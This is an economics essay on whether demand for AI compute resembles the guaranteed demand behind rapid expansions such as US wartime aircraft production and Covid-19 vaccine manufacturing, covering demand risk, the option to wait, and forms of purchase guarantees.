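# Whether demand for AI compute resembles the guaranteed demand behind the fastest industrial expansions

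## How a promised buyer changes the decision to build a factory

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models, and the chips and data centres that provide it. The supply has grown very fast since 2023, mostly with private money. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) by the large American technology companies at $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The companies have to earn that money back from customers, and in most cases no government has promised to cover the shortfall if customers do not buy enough.

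Some of the fastest increases in industrial capacity on record had guaranteed demand, or something near it. Guaranteed demand is a binding promise, by a party able to keep it, to buy the output or cover the loss if others do not. The United States government ordered the warplanes of the Second World War, and several governments bought Covid-19 vaccines before any regulator had approved one. Governments also supported the early market for solar panels by fixing electricity prices for years ahead. Investors have also paid for very fast expansions without such a promise, as in American fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, and many of them lost their money. It therefore matters a good deal which of these cases the demand for AI compute resembles.

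Whether demand for compute is guaranteed matters to forecasters as well as investors, because many forecasts of AI progress take the growth of compute as given. For example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in working time for a skilled person, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Under OpenAI's spending projections, which slow down after about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks half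 the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years late. These delays depend on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. They shrink if AI systems can do that research well on existing chips.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that compute can keep growing exponentially through the end of the decade, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

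### Demand risk

Demand risk is the chance that a finished plant finds too few buyers to repay its cost. The risk is severe when a plant takes years to build, because the builder has to guess demand years ahead. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough figures for compute. An AI lab (a company that develops frontier AI models) can rent chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge fab (chip factory) takes four to five. AI demand is hard to forecast that far ahead because it has grown so fast. Carpinelli and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI lab Anthropic, who observed that when demand has grown by around 1,000% a year for two years running, nobody can usefully forecast the third.

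The builder also pays nearly everything at the start. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of one rack of 72 Nvidia AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. The rack itself accounts for two thirds of that. Running it costs about $190,000 a year. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent such a rack. An owner with no better offer would do well to accept any rent above $190,000 a year, about 3% of the lowest quoted price, because the $4.5 million is already spent. Rents can therefore fall very far in a glut before owners switch off their machines.

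A company that closes a factory recovers little by selling it. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2022) uses the valuations that American firms must file in Chapter 11 bankruptcy. In the average industry, fixed assets would fetch 35% of their book value in a liquidation. Assets that are hard to move, built to order or quick to wear out fetch the least. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) follows sales at three aerospace plants in southern California that closed after the Cold War. The equipment had an average market value of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, after allowing for age, and winding down and selling took years. Other aerospace firms paid more than outsiders did, but they had lost the same military customer. A specialised plant is worth most to firms in its own industry, which have the least use for it when demand has fallen.

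AI chips may hold their value better. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes the industry's argument that a chip no longer suited to training frontier models can be used to run finished models for users, and later for bulk scientific computing. It finds the argument sound in principle. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes such a market, with strong demand even for older chips and customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a single newer one. Yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply. Because each of these uses still depends on demand for compute, moving chips between them protects the owner when better chips arrive, but hardly at all if demand falls generally.

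The best reason to think AI data centres are less exposed to a fall in demand than most plants is that they can pay for themselves quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully used rack rented at on-demand prices does so in about a year, so demand has to hold for much less time than it would for a steelworks. However, long-term customers pay less than the on-demand price, and the estimate doesn't cover the fab that made the chips, which takes far longer to pay for itself.

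### A plant that costs 100

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and lasts five years. It earns 40 a year, or 200 in total, if demand holds, and 5 a year, or 25 in total, if demand fails. Ignoring interest and running costs, if the chance that demand holds is p, the plant earns 200p + 25(1 − p) on average. This equals the cost of 100 when p is 75/175, or about 43%, so a builder who thinks the chance is lower should not build. A lender has more reason for caution because it shares in the loss but not the profit. A lender who insists on being repaid in every case will lend only 25, and the builder must find the other 75 elsewhere.

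Now a government promises to top up the plant's earnings to 20 a year whenever they fall short. The plant will take in at least 100 over five years, so building it is safe whatever the odds, and the same cautious lender will lend the whole sum.

Suppose the chance of success is 30%. Demand then fails 70% of the time, and when it does the government pays 15 a year for five years, or 75 in total, so its expected cost is 52.5. The plant still returns only 77.5 on average, 22.5 less than it cost to build. The guarantee shifts that loss to the government and also gives the builder an expected profit of 30, since the builder now collects 200 if demand succeeds and 100 if it fails. A floor of about 11.4 a year would let the builder break even on average at an expected public cost of 22.5, but the lender could then count on only 57 over the five years.

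A government may sensibly accept such a bargain if it wants the plant for reasons other than its sales, such as winning a war or ending an epidemic. A guarantor that accepts only because it believes demand will hold is in a weaker position, because it is betting on the same demand as the builder with less to gain.

### The value of waiting

So far the builder has had to choose between building now and never building. Usually the builder can also wait and see. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* centres on that option, but the simplest example is in an earlier survey, Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). The example concerns irreversible investment, whose cost the owner cannot recover by selling up.

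A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest the factory is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields a gain of $300, and by the textbook rule it is worth building. But the builder could wait a year and build only if the price goes up. That plan is worth $386 today, because the builder loses a year's sales but avoids building a factory when the price falls. The $86 difference is the value of the option to wait, which the builder gives up by building now. By the textbook rule, building now is worthwhile if the chance of a price rise is above 20%, but if the builder can wait, that chance must be above 88%.

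If a buyer promised to pay about $67 a widget should the market price drop to $50, building the factory now would be worth as much as waiting. The promise would cost the buyer about $86 on average in today's money, which equals the value of the option to wait that the builder gives up.

Pindyck also considers a builder who instead hedges by selling widgets forward on a futures market at a fair price. The hedge removes the risk but doesn't make the factory more valuable, so the builder should still wait, because building today is worth only $300 and waiting is worth $386. A guarantee therefore speeds up construction for a builder with plenty of money only to the extent that the guarantor sells it for less than it is worth, though even a fully priced guarantee can help a builder who depends on a cautious lender.

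The same reasoning applies when a project's value changes randomly and continuously, as in McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). The builder should wait until the project is worth its cost multiplied by β/(β − 1). When the interest rate r equals the yearly return that the builder forgoes by waiting, β is ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value. If r is 4% and volatility is 20%, β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost. At 30% volatility it must be worth about 2.8 times its cost, and at 10% about 1.4 times. A reliable promise to buy reduces σ, so the builder can invest at a lower project value. Uncertainty also affects how much to build. Pindyck found in 1986 that a firm facing moderate uncertainty should hold much less capacity than it would if it could reverse the investment.

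In 1990 Pindyck called the gap between this theory and the evidence disturbing. Kermani and Ma have since narrowed it by finding that uncertainty depresses investment more in industries whose assets have low resale value. They estimate that the effect would disappear if assets could be resold for their full cost.

Two things weaken the case for waiting, and both apply to AI. First, a firm that waits may lose the market to a rival. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that AI firms short of compute would have to ration service or raise prices, which would drive users away. Second, a firm learns nothing by waiting if only building reveals the demand. Pindyck notes that an early stage of a project can then be worth paying for even when the whole project looks unprofitable. Epoch AI expects investors in compute to behave roughly this way, expanding in steps of perhaps tenfold and checking the returns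 before the next one. Longer lead times delay each check, and Epoch AI thinks this could push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

### The forms a promise takes

Governments and companies have supported new plants in many ways. Some shift the risk of weak demand away from the builder, while others only make the plant cheaper or quicker to build.

| Form | What the promiser does | Effect on the builder's demand risk |
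|---|---|---|
| State ownership of the plant | Pays for the plant and owns it, while a company runs it | Removes it: the company has no capital at stake |
| Cost-plus purchase | Buys the output at whatever it cost to make, plus a fee | Removes it for as long as the orders last |
| Advance purchase agreement | Orders a product before it exists or has approval | Removes it for the quantity ordered, though the product may still fail |
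| Guaranteed price | Fixes the price per unit for a set period | Removes it if someone must take all the output; otherwise removes only the price risk |
| Take-or-pay contract | Pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it | Removes it for the length of the contract, if the buyer stays solvent |
| Loan guarantee | Repays the lender if the borrower cannot | Removes the lender's risk; the owner can still lose the money it put in |
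| Investment subsidy | Pays part of the building cost, by grant or tax credit | Leaves it in place, with less money at stake |
| Priority orders | Makes suppliers serve chosen buyers or plants first | Leaves it in place; the gain is in time and materials |

For the plant that costs 100, a subsidy does much less than a promise to buy. A grant of 25 lowers the chance of success the builder needs from 43% to 29%, but the builder still loses 50 if demand fails. The cautious lender still advances only 25, because the grant does not raise what the plant returns if demand fails. Pindyck similarly argues that when investors are very uncertain, tax incentives may have to be very large to have much effect, and that stable, credible government policy may do more.

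A loan guarantee is easy to mistake for demand. It is one kind of backstop, a third party's promise to pay a borrower's debt or rent if the borrower cannot. A backstop can get a plant financed, but it doesn't commit anyone to buy the plant's output, so the plant may stand empty.

How long the promise lasts matters as much as its form. If the floor of 20 a year covers only the first two of the plant's five years, the worst case brings in 55, and the builder needs a 31% chance of success, compared with none under the full floor. Many contracts for compute raise a similar problem, because a chip may wear out before its contract ends, or a fab may outlast every contract its owner can get.

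The buyer must also be able to pay when demand fails. Cloud companies often sell compute on contracts with a minimum annual spend, which work much like take-or-pay. Suppose the plant's floor of 20 comes from such a customer, whose own income depends on the same demand, and who goes under in half of the cases where demand fails. The builder then needs a 27% chance of success, down from 43% without the contract. But if demand and the customer both fail, the plant still earns only 25, so a lender who insists on repayment in every case will lend no more than it would have otherwise.

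## American warplanes, 1940 to 1945

On 16 May 1940, with German armies overrunning western Europe, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 military planes. According to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, that was about as many aircraft as American firms had built since the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. The firms delivered 2,141 military planes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. Governments bought all of them, and the American government also provided nearly nine tenths of the money for aircraft plants.

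The figures below come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the same history. Airframe weight is the weight of a plane's structure without its engines, and here it includes spare parts. The weight series begins in 1940.

| Year | Military planes | Multiple of year before | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Multiple of year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 | 24.6 | – |
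| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |
| 1945 (to August) | 46,001 | 0.7 at a yearly rate | 580.3 | 0.8 at a yearly rate |

Production grew fastest in 1941, 3.2-fold by number of planes and 3.7-fold by weight. From 1940 to 1944 it doubled each year on average by number and grew about 2.6-fold a year by weight. From 1940 to 1943, before the military began to cut its orders, the averages were 2.4-fold and 3.1-fold.

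The two measures differ because the average plane became almost three times as heavy, from about 4,000 pounds in 1940 to 11,400 in 1944. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of air force statistics, shows that trainers fell from 48% of the planes in 1941, when the services had pilots to teach, to 8% in 1944, while heavy bombers rose from about 300 a year to about 16,000. Weight better reflects how much work the factories did, since a B-17 bomber cost about four times as much as a P-51 fighter in 1944. By dollar value, output grew 30-fold over the four years, or about 2.3-fold a year. That figure lies between the other two partly because prices fell as output rose.

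Monthly deliveries peaked at about 9,100 planes in March 1944. The slowdown that year is weak evidence of what the factories could have produced, because by then the country had more factory capacity than its orders required and the military was cutting its programmes.

### Why firms held back in 1940

Foreign governments started the expansion. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, records that by the end of June 1940 Britain and France had committed $72 million to American aircraft firms to enlarge plants and speed up production, on top of what they paid for the planes. Britain added $51 million by February 1941. Their money and orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, and may have brought the wartime peak forward by as much as a year.

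The American government's own orders stalled that summer. In late June Congress cut the maximum profit on government aircraft contracts from 12% of cost to 8%, and the manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33.

The firms pressed hardest for a change in tax law. They said that under the existing rules a company would need 16 to 20 years to deduct the cost of a new factory from its taxable income. At 5% a year, a firm whose orders stopped after five years would have deducted only a quarter of the cost from its wartime profits and would be left with an unneeded factory. The United States was not yet at war, and the emergency might have ended even sooner. In 1940 Time magazine reported that manufacturers and investors remembered the Hog Island shipyard of the First World War, which was useless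 by 1923. The Treasury had taken that loss, but the shareholders of Packard, a car maker with $30 million of aircraft-engine equipment in prospect, did not want to take a similar one.

Firms also worried that new factories would compete with them after the war. The larger manufacturers opposed a plan for the government to build standby plants, and Hamilton Standard, which dominated the market for hydraulic propellers, told an Air Corps officer that it wanted to keep its monopoly. Such firms would have had reason to resist new factories even with every order guaranteed.

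To many people at the time, the industry seemed to be on strike for higher profits. The War Department was more sympathetic. The companies were young, with little capital and no experience of mass production, and the risk they described was real. They expanded quickly for Britain and France, which helped pay for the plant, and this supports their account.

Early in October 1940 Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms write off plant built for the emergency over five years. These changes made it easier to sign contracts, though some manufacturers with plenty of well-paid British work were still not eager for American orders.

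### Who paid for the factories

A faster write-off lowers a firm's tax bill while it has taxable profits, but it doesn't bring in orders. Many companies and banks still refused to take the remaining risk. The government then offered three other ways to pay for a plant.

A manufacturer that wanted to own its factory could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era government lender. A manufacturer could instead sign an Emergency Plant Facilities contract, under which it borrowed from a bank or a government lender and the government promised to repay the full cost in at most five yearly instalments. The government then took title unless the manufacturer chose to buy the plant. Most often, the government paid for the plant itself and leased it to a company, usually through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up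 in August 1940.

*Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (White, 1949) describes the Defense Plant Corporation's first lease, made with Packard that September. Packard was to build 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month, two thirds of them for Britain, so Britain paid $16 million for the machinery and the Corporation paid $8 million, keeping title to its share. Packard owed the Corporation $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the American government. It could add this to the engine's price but could charge nothing else for the use of the machines, so the government was in effect paying the rent to itself. At full output, the rent would have covered the $8 million in 20 months. If the American orders stopped, Packard would owe no more rent and the Corporation would be left with the machines.

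Packard could also buy the machinery, but only all of it. The price was the original cost plus 4% interest a year, less either 10% a year for depreciation or the rent already paid, whichever gave the higher price. After five years of full production, the price would have been about 70% of the original cost. Packard had no money invested in the machines, so it could gain if they proved useful in peacetime without risking a loss on them.

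Firms and officials came to prefer the lease by a wide margin. White puts the value of all plant approved under Emergency Plant Facilities contracts at $342 million, and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's loans for plant came to about $330 million. Each is about 2% of the roughly $17 billion that the government spent on industrial plant of all kinds during the war. One reason was that few aircraft firms could have borrowed enough. A lease also left the company with no debt on a factory whose only customer might disappear.

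From 1940 to 1945, investment in aircraft plants came to $3.84 billion. The government paid 89% of that, mainly by way of the Defense Plant Corporation, and private investors paid the rest, about $420 million. In the First World War, the government directly financed only about a tenth of new industrial plant, but White points out that this figure understates its role, because the War Department often let firms include the cost of a new factory in the price of their supplies and then keep the factory.

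The contracts for the planes removed much of the remaining risk. According to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), most were cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which the government paid audited costs plus a fee per aircraft agreed beforehand. The fee did not rise with costs, so a company earned more by delivering more planes. By the end of the war the law limited the markup to 4%. Most manufacturers had lower profit margins than before or after the war, but they had very little of their own capital at stake.

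None of these arrangements committed the government to keep buying planes for the life of a factory. A company that had built its factory with its own money would have needed such a promise, or something close to it, but a company that leased one could manage with orders for the next year or two.

With the state carrying the risk, the country built more capacity than it needed. Surplus machine tools appeared in 1942, and by the end of 1943 there were clearly too many munitions plants in general. One reason was that factories produced far more planes per square foot than planners had expected. Some plants also failed outright, such as one in New Orleans that cost $23 million and delivered two transport planes before the war ended. For a government at war, spare factories were a much smaller problem than a shortage of bombers, but a private investor would have had to count them as a loss.

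### Materials, workers and car factories

The new factories were slow to open despite the money behind them. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-plane plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Yet the industry delivered 3.8 times as much airframe weight that month, excluding spare parts, as it had a year earlier. This growth came from existing plants and their extensions. Most aircraft plants had been working little more than one shift a day before the war, so they could increase output before any new buildings were finished.

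They also had designs ready. Before the United States entered the war, engineers had started work on all twelve of the main combat planes listed in *The Production Record*. Leaving out the B-17, which the Air Corps was slow to order, planes begun before 1939 took about four and a quarter years on average to go from first design to the 500th delivery, while those begun later took about three.

Materials were the next difficulty. Robert Lovett, the War Department's senior civilian for aviation, estimated in January 1942 that the aircraft programme would need more than 80% of the country's aluminium, and complained that the Navy was using it for ships' galleys and soda fountains. Some manufacturers hoarded what they could get. In the second quarter of 1943 the government adopted the Controlled Materials Plan, which allocated steel, copper and aluminium to agencies, which then divided their shares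 among their contractors. After that summer, aluminium shortages seldom held up production.

It is hard to say how much the plan contributed. New ways of working aluminium were easing the worst shortages at about the same time, and the head of the government's Aircraft Production Board had blamed the delays of early 1943 mainly on poor management. The plan also came late. In April 1943 the industry was already delivering more than half the monthly weight it would reach at its peak in May 1944. Priority had mattered earlier, though less formally. In 1940 many small firms preferred ordinary civilian work to the gamble of making aircraft parts. During 1941 they began to find that companies without war work had trouble getting materials and equipment, which made subcontracting much more attractive.

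The aircraft industry, including its suppliers, employed about 100,000 people in January 1940 and almost 2.1 million in December 1943. After a decade of depression, it could at first hire from the unemployed. But Ilzetzki notes that the economy was close to full employment by the time of Pearl Harbor, so most of the growth in output came when few unemployed workers were left to hire. Manufacturers then hired many more women and Black workers. They could use people without experience because they were moving from building each plane largely by hand to assembly lines, where each worker needed to learn only one task. In 1942 they had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce, because so many workers left.

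Seven car companies or divisions, working under licence, built 43% of the military aircraft engines that the services accepted between July 1940 and August 1945 (346,000 of 802,000). Car makers had much less success with whole planes. Ford was the main exception. Its giant plant at Willow Run, Michigan, started slowly, delivering 24 bombers in 1942, but it delivered almost 4,000 in 1944. That year the plant produced more than half as much airframe weight as all of Germany.

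These companies had capacity to spare because the government stopped them from making cars. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, describes how industry leaders resisted the cuts, arguing wrongly that they could convert only a small part of their plant to military work. The government ended production of passenger cars in February 1942, and later of refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners. In 1939 the car industry had used 18% of the country's steel and 80% of its rubber. A private buyer could have outbid car makers for some of this steel and rubber, but could not have ordered them to stop making cars.

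### Whether the orders made factories more productive

In January 1943 Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17, and a year later 18,600. Economists have long treated such figures as proof that factories learn by producing. Ilzetzki objects that the military gave orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so a plant may have received large orders because it was improving, rather than improving because it received them.

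To separate the two, Ilzetzki used the monthly reports that every wartime aircraft maker had to file with the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 models and give the hours of work that went into the last plane each plant delivered that month. He then needed a measure of demand that did not depend on how well any one plant was run. Commanders chose between fighters and bombers according to the state of the war, so when other plants made more bombers, a given bomber plant was probably facing higher demand too. He therefore measured demand at each plant by the output of all the other plants making the same broad type.

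Ilzetzki found that each extra 1% of demand raised the average plant's total factor productivity, its output for a given amount of labour and capital, by about a third of 1%. If that held for large changes, a doubling of demand would raise productivity by about a quarter. The gain over the following year was 60% to 100% larger in plants that had been short of capacity at the start of the war. His measures of shortage included the number of shifts a plant ran, the hours its staff worked and how scarce labour was in its area. Plants short of capacity also sent about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, while the others did not. His evidence that the busiest plants were quicker to adopt assembly lines is weaker, as he acknowledges.

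The method assumes that plants building the same type of aircraft did not become more productive together for reasons other than demand. This may not hold for the big bombers. Boeing, Douglas and Vega built the B-17 as a team, and Consolidated, Douglas and Ford pooled their work on the B-24, so an improvement at one plant could have raised output at the others without any change in demand. Shared improvements are a weaker explanation for the difference between plants with and without slack, since both could have copied them.

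Field finds that total factor productivity across American manufacturing was lower in 1948 than in 1941. He attributes this to factories having learned to make things that almost nobody wanted in peacetime, under shortages that did not last, while car and appliance makers lost years of practice with their own products. Productivity rose over the same years in railways, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade, which had received little wartime investment and had learned to manage without it. Field was responding to the economist Robert Gordon, who argued in 2016 that the lessons of war production had made American industry permanently more efficient.

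The two findings are compatible. Ilzetzki measures how well plants made warplanes while the government was buying them, and Field measures how well manufacturers made everything else after those purchases ended. Ilzetzki finds one lasting benefit. Among plants that had run close to capacity, those that produced the most during the war took out more patents in the following decade. That could be true even if manufacturing as a whole lost ground. Ilzetzki's result matters more for the capacity ramp, because it means that heavy orders drew extra output from plants that already seemed to be at capacity.

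### When the orders stopped

The government began cutting orders well before the war ended, and employment in plants supervised by the Army Air Forces fell by more than 20% in 1944. The German surrender in May 1945 and the Japanese surrender in August brought much larger cancellations. Factories delivered 436 B-24s in March 1945 and none in July. The total weight of aircraft delivered each month fell by 56% between March and August. Employment in the industry dropped from about 1.23 million in July to 500,000 in August.

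Workers lost their jobs at once, but their employers were far better protected. Under the Contract Settlement Act of July 1944, the government paid firms for the work and preparations already done on a cancelled contract, plus a reasonable profit on that work. The companies lost their future orders, but the government owned most of the empty factories.

The government found buyers for fewer than half of its factories in the first two years after the war. White reports that by the end of September 1947 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had passed on industrial property worth about $4.6 billion for disposal. Nearly all of it came from the Defense Plant Corporation, and it covered every branch of war industry. The disposal agency had sold $1.6 billion of it, in some cases keeping a right to take the plant back. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation had earlier sold about $500 million more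 itself. Buyers may have paid much less than those values, since the specialised equipment of the Californian aerospace plants sold for little when they closed after the Cold War.

The largest plant the Army Air Forces sponsored was a Dodge engine factory in Chicago, which cost $173 million including its tools. It had as much floor space as the entire American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it made about 18,000 engines for B-29 bombers.

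## Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 to 2021

A vaccine maker normally waits to build a large factory until a trial has shown that the vaccine works. Waiting saves money because many candidates fail, but *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimates that mass vaccination then starts at least six months after approval. In 2020, several governments paid companies to build while the trials were still running. World output of Covid-19 vaccines then rose from almost nothing to 11.2 billion doses in a year, according to IFPMA's *11 billion COVID-19 vaccines produced in 2021*, a statement by three industry bodies.

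A vaccine maker in 2020 faced the risk that its product would not work at all, whereas the American government could be fairly sure in 1940 that the bombers it ordered would fly. The risk of too little demand was small at first, because almost every government wanted a working vaccine. The contracts therefore differed mainly in who would pay if the trials failed.

### Operation Warp Speed

The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, was a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services. The two departments had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, mostly to six companies, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress.

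Officials spread the money over three technologies in case one of them failed. Moderna used messenger RNA, as did Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. No approved vaccine had used it before. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used modified viruses, and Novavax and Sanofi used proteins. The government ordered 100 million doses from each company in the first round. Those orders and the development money attached to them came to about $12.8 billion by November 2020.

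Every company except Pfizer received payments as it reached agreed milestones, whether or not the regulator had authorised its vaccine. If a candidate failed, the government could cancel the contract but would still owe the company for work already done. These terms let the companies fit out plants, buy equipment and sign up suppliers during the final trials.

The government also reserved factory space. Since 2012 BARDA, a federal agency for medical emergencies, had supported centres that were supposed to be ready for a pandemic. Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed* reports that BARDA awarded two partners nearly $900 million without competitive bidding, to secure capacity before private firms could take it.

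The government also used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, because money could not buy supplies already promised to someone else. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) explains that a supplier must fill a priority-rated order before any unrated one, may not charge more for it, and has legal protection if it breaks other contracts as a result. The vaccine maker passes the rating down to its own suppliers. All six vaccine candidates eventually had a priority rating.

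The priority ratings for vaccine production also hurt patients who needed other medicines. Catalent, which filled vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, had to break a contract to package a drug for thyroid eye disease. Officials told GAO that the ratings were beginning to crowd out other medicines, including seasonal flu vaccine. Bown adds that the ratings may have made later shortages worse, because suppliers could not raise their prices and so had less reason to expand.

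### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna had never sold a product and had no commercial factory. Pfizer was one of the world's largest drug companies, and it refused US government funding for development. The table uses figures from GAO and Bown.

| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| American money for trials and scale-up, April to July 2020 | $955 million | None |
| First order | 100 million doses, 11 August 2020 | 100 million doses, 21 July 2020 |
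| Price per dose | $12.25, plus $3 for authorisation by 31 January 2021 | $19.50 |
| When the government paid | At milestones, before authorisation | On delivery, after authorisation |
| Cost to the government if the vaccine failed | The development money and any milestone payments | Nothing |
| Date of authorisation | 18 December 2020 | 11 December 2020 |
| Next 200 million doses, ordered by 11 February 2021 | $3.42 billion | $4.02 billion |
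| Supplied to the government by the end of February 2021 | 55 million doses | 48 million doses |
| Supplied by American plants by the end of 2021 | About 300 million doses | About 600 million doses |

The government committed $5.90 billion for Moderna's first 300 million doses, or $19.66 each, including development money and a bonus for speed. Without the development money, Moderna's price looks much lower. Pfizer's first 300 million doses cost $5.97 billion, or $19.91 each. The government paid almost the same for both vaccines, but it carried much of the risk of failure for Moderna and none for Pfizer.

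Moderna could hardly have worked on Pfizer's terms. Pfizer's contract paid nothing if the trials failed, so a lender who required certain repayment would not have lent against it. Pfizer could pay from its own funds. According to its *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access*, the company put more than $2 billion at risk on the vaccine, including $500 million to scale up manufacturing. The first American order was worth slightly less than that total, so Pfizer was also counting on sales to other governments or on later American orders. Pfizer had started before the first order came, announcing in May 2020 that it would spend $150 million to make room in four of its plants by moving production of some existing medicines to outside contractors.

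Pfizer's case suggests that a rich company may need very little guarantee when it is confident of finding buyers. The July order fixed a price and a quantity, and also protected Pfizer from what economists call hold-up, in which a government pushes the price down towards the cost of making each dose once a firm has built its plant.

Pfizer's vaccine did have some government support, however. Pfizer's partner BioNTech received €475 million from the German government and the European Union for trials and European factories. Pfizer had also turned down a priority rating, and by December 2020 it was short of supplies, perhaps because suppliers were filling its rivals' orders first. It had plenty of money but still needed the state's help to get materials. Its chief executive asked for that help, and the contract of 22 December included a rating.

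*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) notes that the capacity Pfizer built at its own risk was not enough to serve the world in 2021. Pfizer's chief executive told Fortune in 2021 that countries ordered set numbers of doses for each quarter, and that the company took on new customers as it found it could make more.

### How fast output grew

Operation Warp Speed had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but only 63.7 million had been released by the end of that month, according to *GAO* (Craven 2021), a news report on an earlier audit. Weekly releases then tripled, from an average of 8 million doses up to mid-February to 24 million between late February and late March. By the end of March Pfizer and Moderna had each supplied more than 90 million doses.

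The best quarterly figures for worldwide output come from a forecast that the University of St.Gallen made during 2021. It put output at 11.1 billion doses for the year, with just over 3 billion in the third quarter and just under 5 billion in the fourth, which leaves roughly 3 billion for the first half. The total was very close to the industry's later count. The data firm Airfinity, in *More than a billion available stock of Western COVID-19 vaccines*, put production in the second half of the year at 1.5 billion doses a month, which also fits the forecast.

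American vaccine production fell behind once the government had ordered enough doses for its own population. Bown's figures show the European Union passing the United States in total doses produced in May 2021 and India passing it in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants 1 billion. Pfizer and Moderna expanded in the United States, but they added much more capacity in Europe. When the American government bought another 500 million Pfizer doses in July 2021 to donate abroad, the contract did not appear to require any new capacity.

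### What more capacity would have been worth

A group of economists that included Michael Kremer, Christopher Snyder and Juan Camilo Castillo advised governments during the pandemic and estimated the value of having vaccine capacity sooner. Castillo and colleagues assumed that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output alone, to allow for harm to health and education. On that assumption, capacity for 3 billion courses a year, where a course is all the doses one person needs, was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 a course. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have been worth $989 billion if it opened in April 2021 and $576 billion if it opened in July. Vaccine makers were charging between $6 and $40 a course.

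Ahuja and colleagues compared what governments did with what their model recommended in August 2020. The table shows their early 2021 estimates of the effect of building capacity before approval.

| Capacity built before approval | Courses a year, United States | Vaccination complete, United States | Courses a year, world | Vaccination complete, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | October 2021 | – | September 2022 |
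| Actual | 0.45 billion | July 2021 | 3.75 billion | June 2022 |
| Recommended | 1.05 billion | March 2021 | 7.12 billion | October 2021 |

The United States spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates. In *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics*, Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) say it should have spent more than three times as much on 27. They value the actual early capacity at $390 billion for the United States and $1.6 trillion for the world, and estimate that the recommended capacity would have added another $167 billion and $1.14 trillion, respectively.

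Private companies alone would have built far less vaccine capacity than even the amount actually built. Vaccine prices were far below the benefit to society. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that raising capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society but would bring companies only about $30 billion in revenue. A fixed price also gives no reward for speed. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a firm with a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each earns $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but finishing in a month requires twelve times the capacity. Bown points out that a plant large enough to end the pandemic quickly would soon have nothing to make, and the makers of bioreactors and other inputs also worried that their demand would dry up.

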